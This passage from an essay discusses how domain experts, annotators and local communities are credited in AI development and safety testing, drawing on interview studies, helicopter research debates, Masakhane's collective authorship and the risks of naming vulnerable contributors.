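The second condition can unfairly exclude the teacher if the engineer sends the draft only to colleagues in California, because the teacher never gets to review it. To prevent this, the ICMJE says anyone who meets the first condition should get the opportunity to meet the others. If the teacher doesn't read English, the team can translate the draft or go through it with her in her own language, and pay her for the time. She and the engineer don't have to be able to check each other's contributions, such as the engineer's code or her memories of the radio broadcasts.

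### How developers see the experts they depend on

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest account of why this work earns so little credit. The researchers interviewed 53 people building AI for fields such as health, farming and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that work on models brought prestige, publications and jobs, while work on data was slow and hard to get funded.

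Nearly all the developers (92%) had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem causes worse problems later. In 43% of cases, they had made decisions about a subject they didn't know well enough. One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers could have told them this before the model was trained, but teams mostly consulted such experts to collect data or after something had gone wrong.

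Conflicting rewards caused data cascades for 17 of the 53 practitioners, including eight of the 14 in Africa but only two of the 16 in the United States. Managers of partner organisations sometimes got credit in publications or press coverage, while the frontline workers who collected the data did not. One Indian health worker had stopped being careful with data because her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however well she did the work. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend "shared rewards", including joint publications.

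A second study, *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022), is based on interviews with 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. It suggests that the developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data turned out badly, some developers described the experts as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that experts should help create both the datasets and the models.

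Both studies rely on interviews with developers, so they are better evidence of developers' attitudes than of what the experts could have contributed. Neither study was about safety testing, but published papers show a similar pattern. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers about building machine learning systems with experts. The papers often left "expert" undefined. Researchers rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education and mostly used experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data. The search covered only papers with phrases like "domain expert" in the title, so it would have missed projects in which researchers worked closely with residents but called them something else.

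Later work has moved to other questions. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) builds on the 2021 interviews but examines how practitioners decide which data to trust, including model-generated data. As models produce more of the data, the people who check it may become even less visible.

### Helicopter research and Masakhane

Researchers in global health have argued about credit for much longer than AI researchers have. They use the term "helicopter research" for studies in which scientists from a rich country collect data or samples in a poorer one, leave, and publish with little or no involvement from local researchers. An AI company can do the same by hiring Amharic speakers online for a week and publishing the harms they describe under its own employees' names.

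The Cape Town Statement, which grew out of a world conference on research integrity in 2022, calls for fair partnerships that begin when researchers plan a study. Some journals also ask authors to explain how local researchers took part. There is little evidence yet that these measures have changed who makes the decisions. Counting local authors can't show who made them, because a team can add a local name to a finished paper.

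A reform in language technology gives some reason for doubt. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting about annotators had been improving since 2018, rose slightly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. They can't tell what would have happened without the checklist, but it evidently didn't transform how papers describe annotators.

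Masakhane, a community that builds language technology for African languages, opened its research to anyone, with no required qualifications or fixed roles. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that it attracted more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within about a year. Participants could start as translators and learn to train models through tutorials, while experienced researchers from abroad learned about the languages from them. The community produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and over ten participants later published their own work at conference workshops.

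The paper lists nearly 50 authors, including someone from South Africa's parliament. Their names are in reverse alphabetical order by first name, so the order doesn't indicate rank. The symbol ∀, which means "for all" in mathematics, comes before the names and represents the whole community. An earlier paper, *Masakhane* (2020), listed its authors in random order "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order".

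This is good evidence that people without research training can do more than supply data. It is weaker evidence about authorship itself, because Masakhane also offered mentoring, free tools and a say in what to study. Several hundred participants were credited only through the symbol, which won't help them get a job. Volunteers who checked translations often asked family and friends for advice, so even a list of 50 authors probably leaves out people who helped.

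### When authorship is the wrong reward

Paying someone to rate answers for an afternoon doesn't make them an author, and most raters wouldn't want to take responsibility for a paper they had no part in planning. Independent raters are also useful because they have no stake in the result. Someone who helped write a test may be too quick to approve its items. The *XL-SafetyBench* team kept annotators' judgments separate partly to limit bias from its co-authors.

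Authorship is also a poor substitute for money. A young academic may gain a lot from a publication, but a retired fraud investigator or a farmer gains almost nothing. Projects should pay contributors who aren't doing the work as part of a salaried job, whether or not they become authors.

Long author lists make it harder to see who did what. If a paper has 50 authors, readers can't tell from the list whether a teacher from an upland region identified 30 harms or corrected three sentences. A CRediT statement, which lists each author's roles, helps. But the team would also have to describe each person's work in plain language, because the role "conceptualization" could mean either devising the experiment or identifying the harms.

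Public credit can endanger some contributors, such as a Thai expert who writes insults to the king for a test. Removing their names may not protect them. *CulturALL* labels its annotators by letter but also gives each one's nationality and language, which could identify someone if few people from that country work in the field. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that demands for better reporting shouldn't lead researchers to collect personal details when it's unsafe. Anonymity conflicts with the ICMJE's fourth condition for authorship, since a hidden author can't publicly defend the work. A team can still describe what an unnamed expert did, and a trusted institution can keep a private record that the expert could use later.

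### How credit affects who gets replaced

A manager who reads in a paper that "native speakers translated and checked the items" will compare their fees with the cost of machine translation. If the paper credits one upland teacher with finding 30 of the 70 harms, the manager has to consider whether a model would have found them.

Experts may fear that they will lose future work if they share what they know. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Professional Input* that professionals who spell out their implicit knowledge for AI systems may speed up the automation of their own expertise. They did not measure this effect, but their argument applies to the teacher once she has explained the gardening phrase. Authorship wouldn't protect her from that, though it would give other teams a reason to ask her what else is missing.

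The way a project uses experts can also make them look more replaceable than they are. If a team asks the teacher only to label answers, it will see only the part of her knowledge that a model can most easily copy. It may then replace her without learning whether she could have found new harms. A team can avoid this by recording who proposed each test item, who changed it and why, with codes instead of names for people who need anonymity. It could then compare how many previously unknown failures came from items proposed by engineers, regional experts and models.
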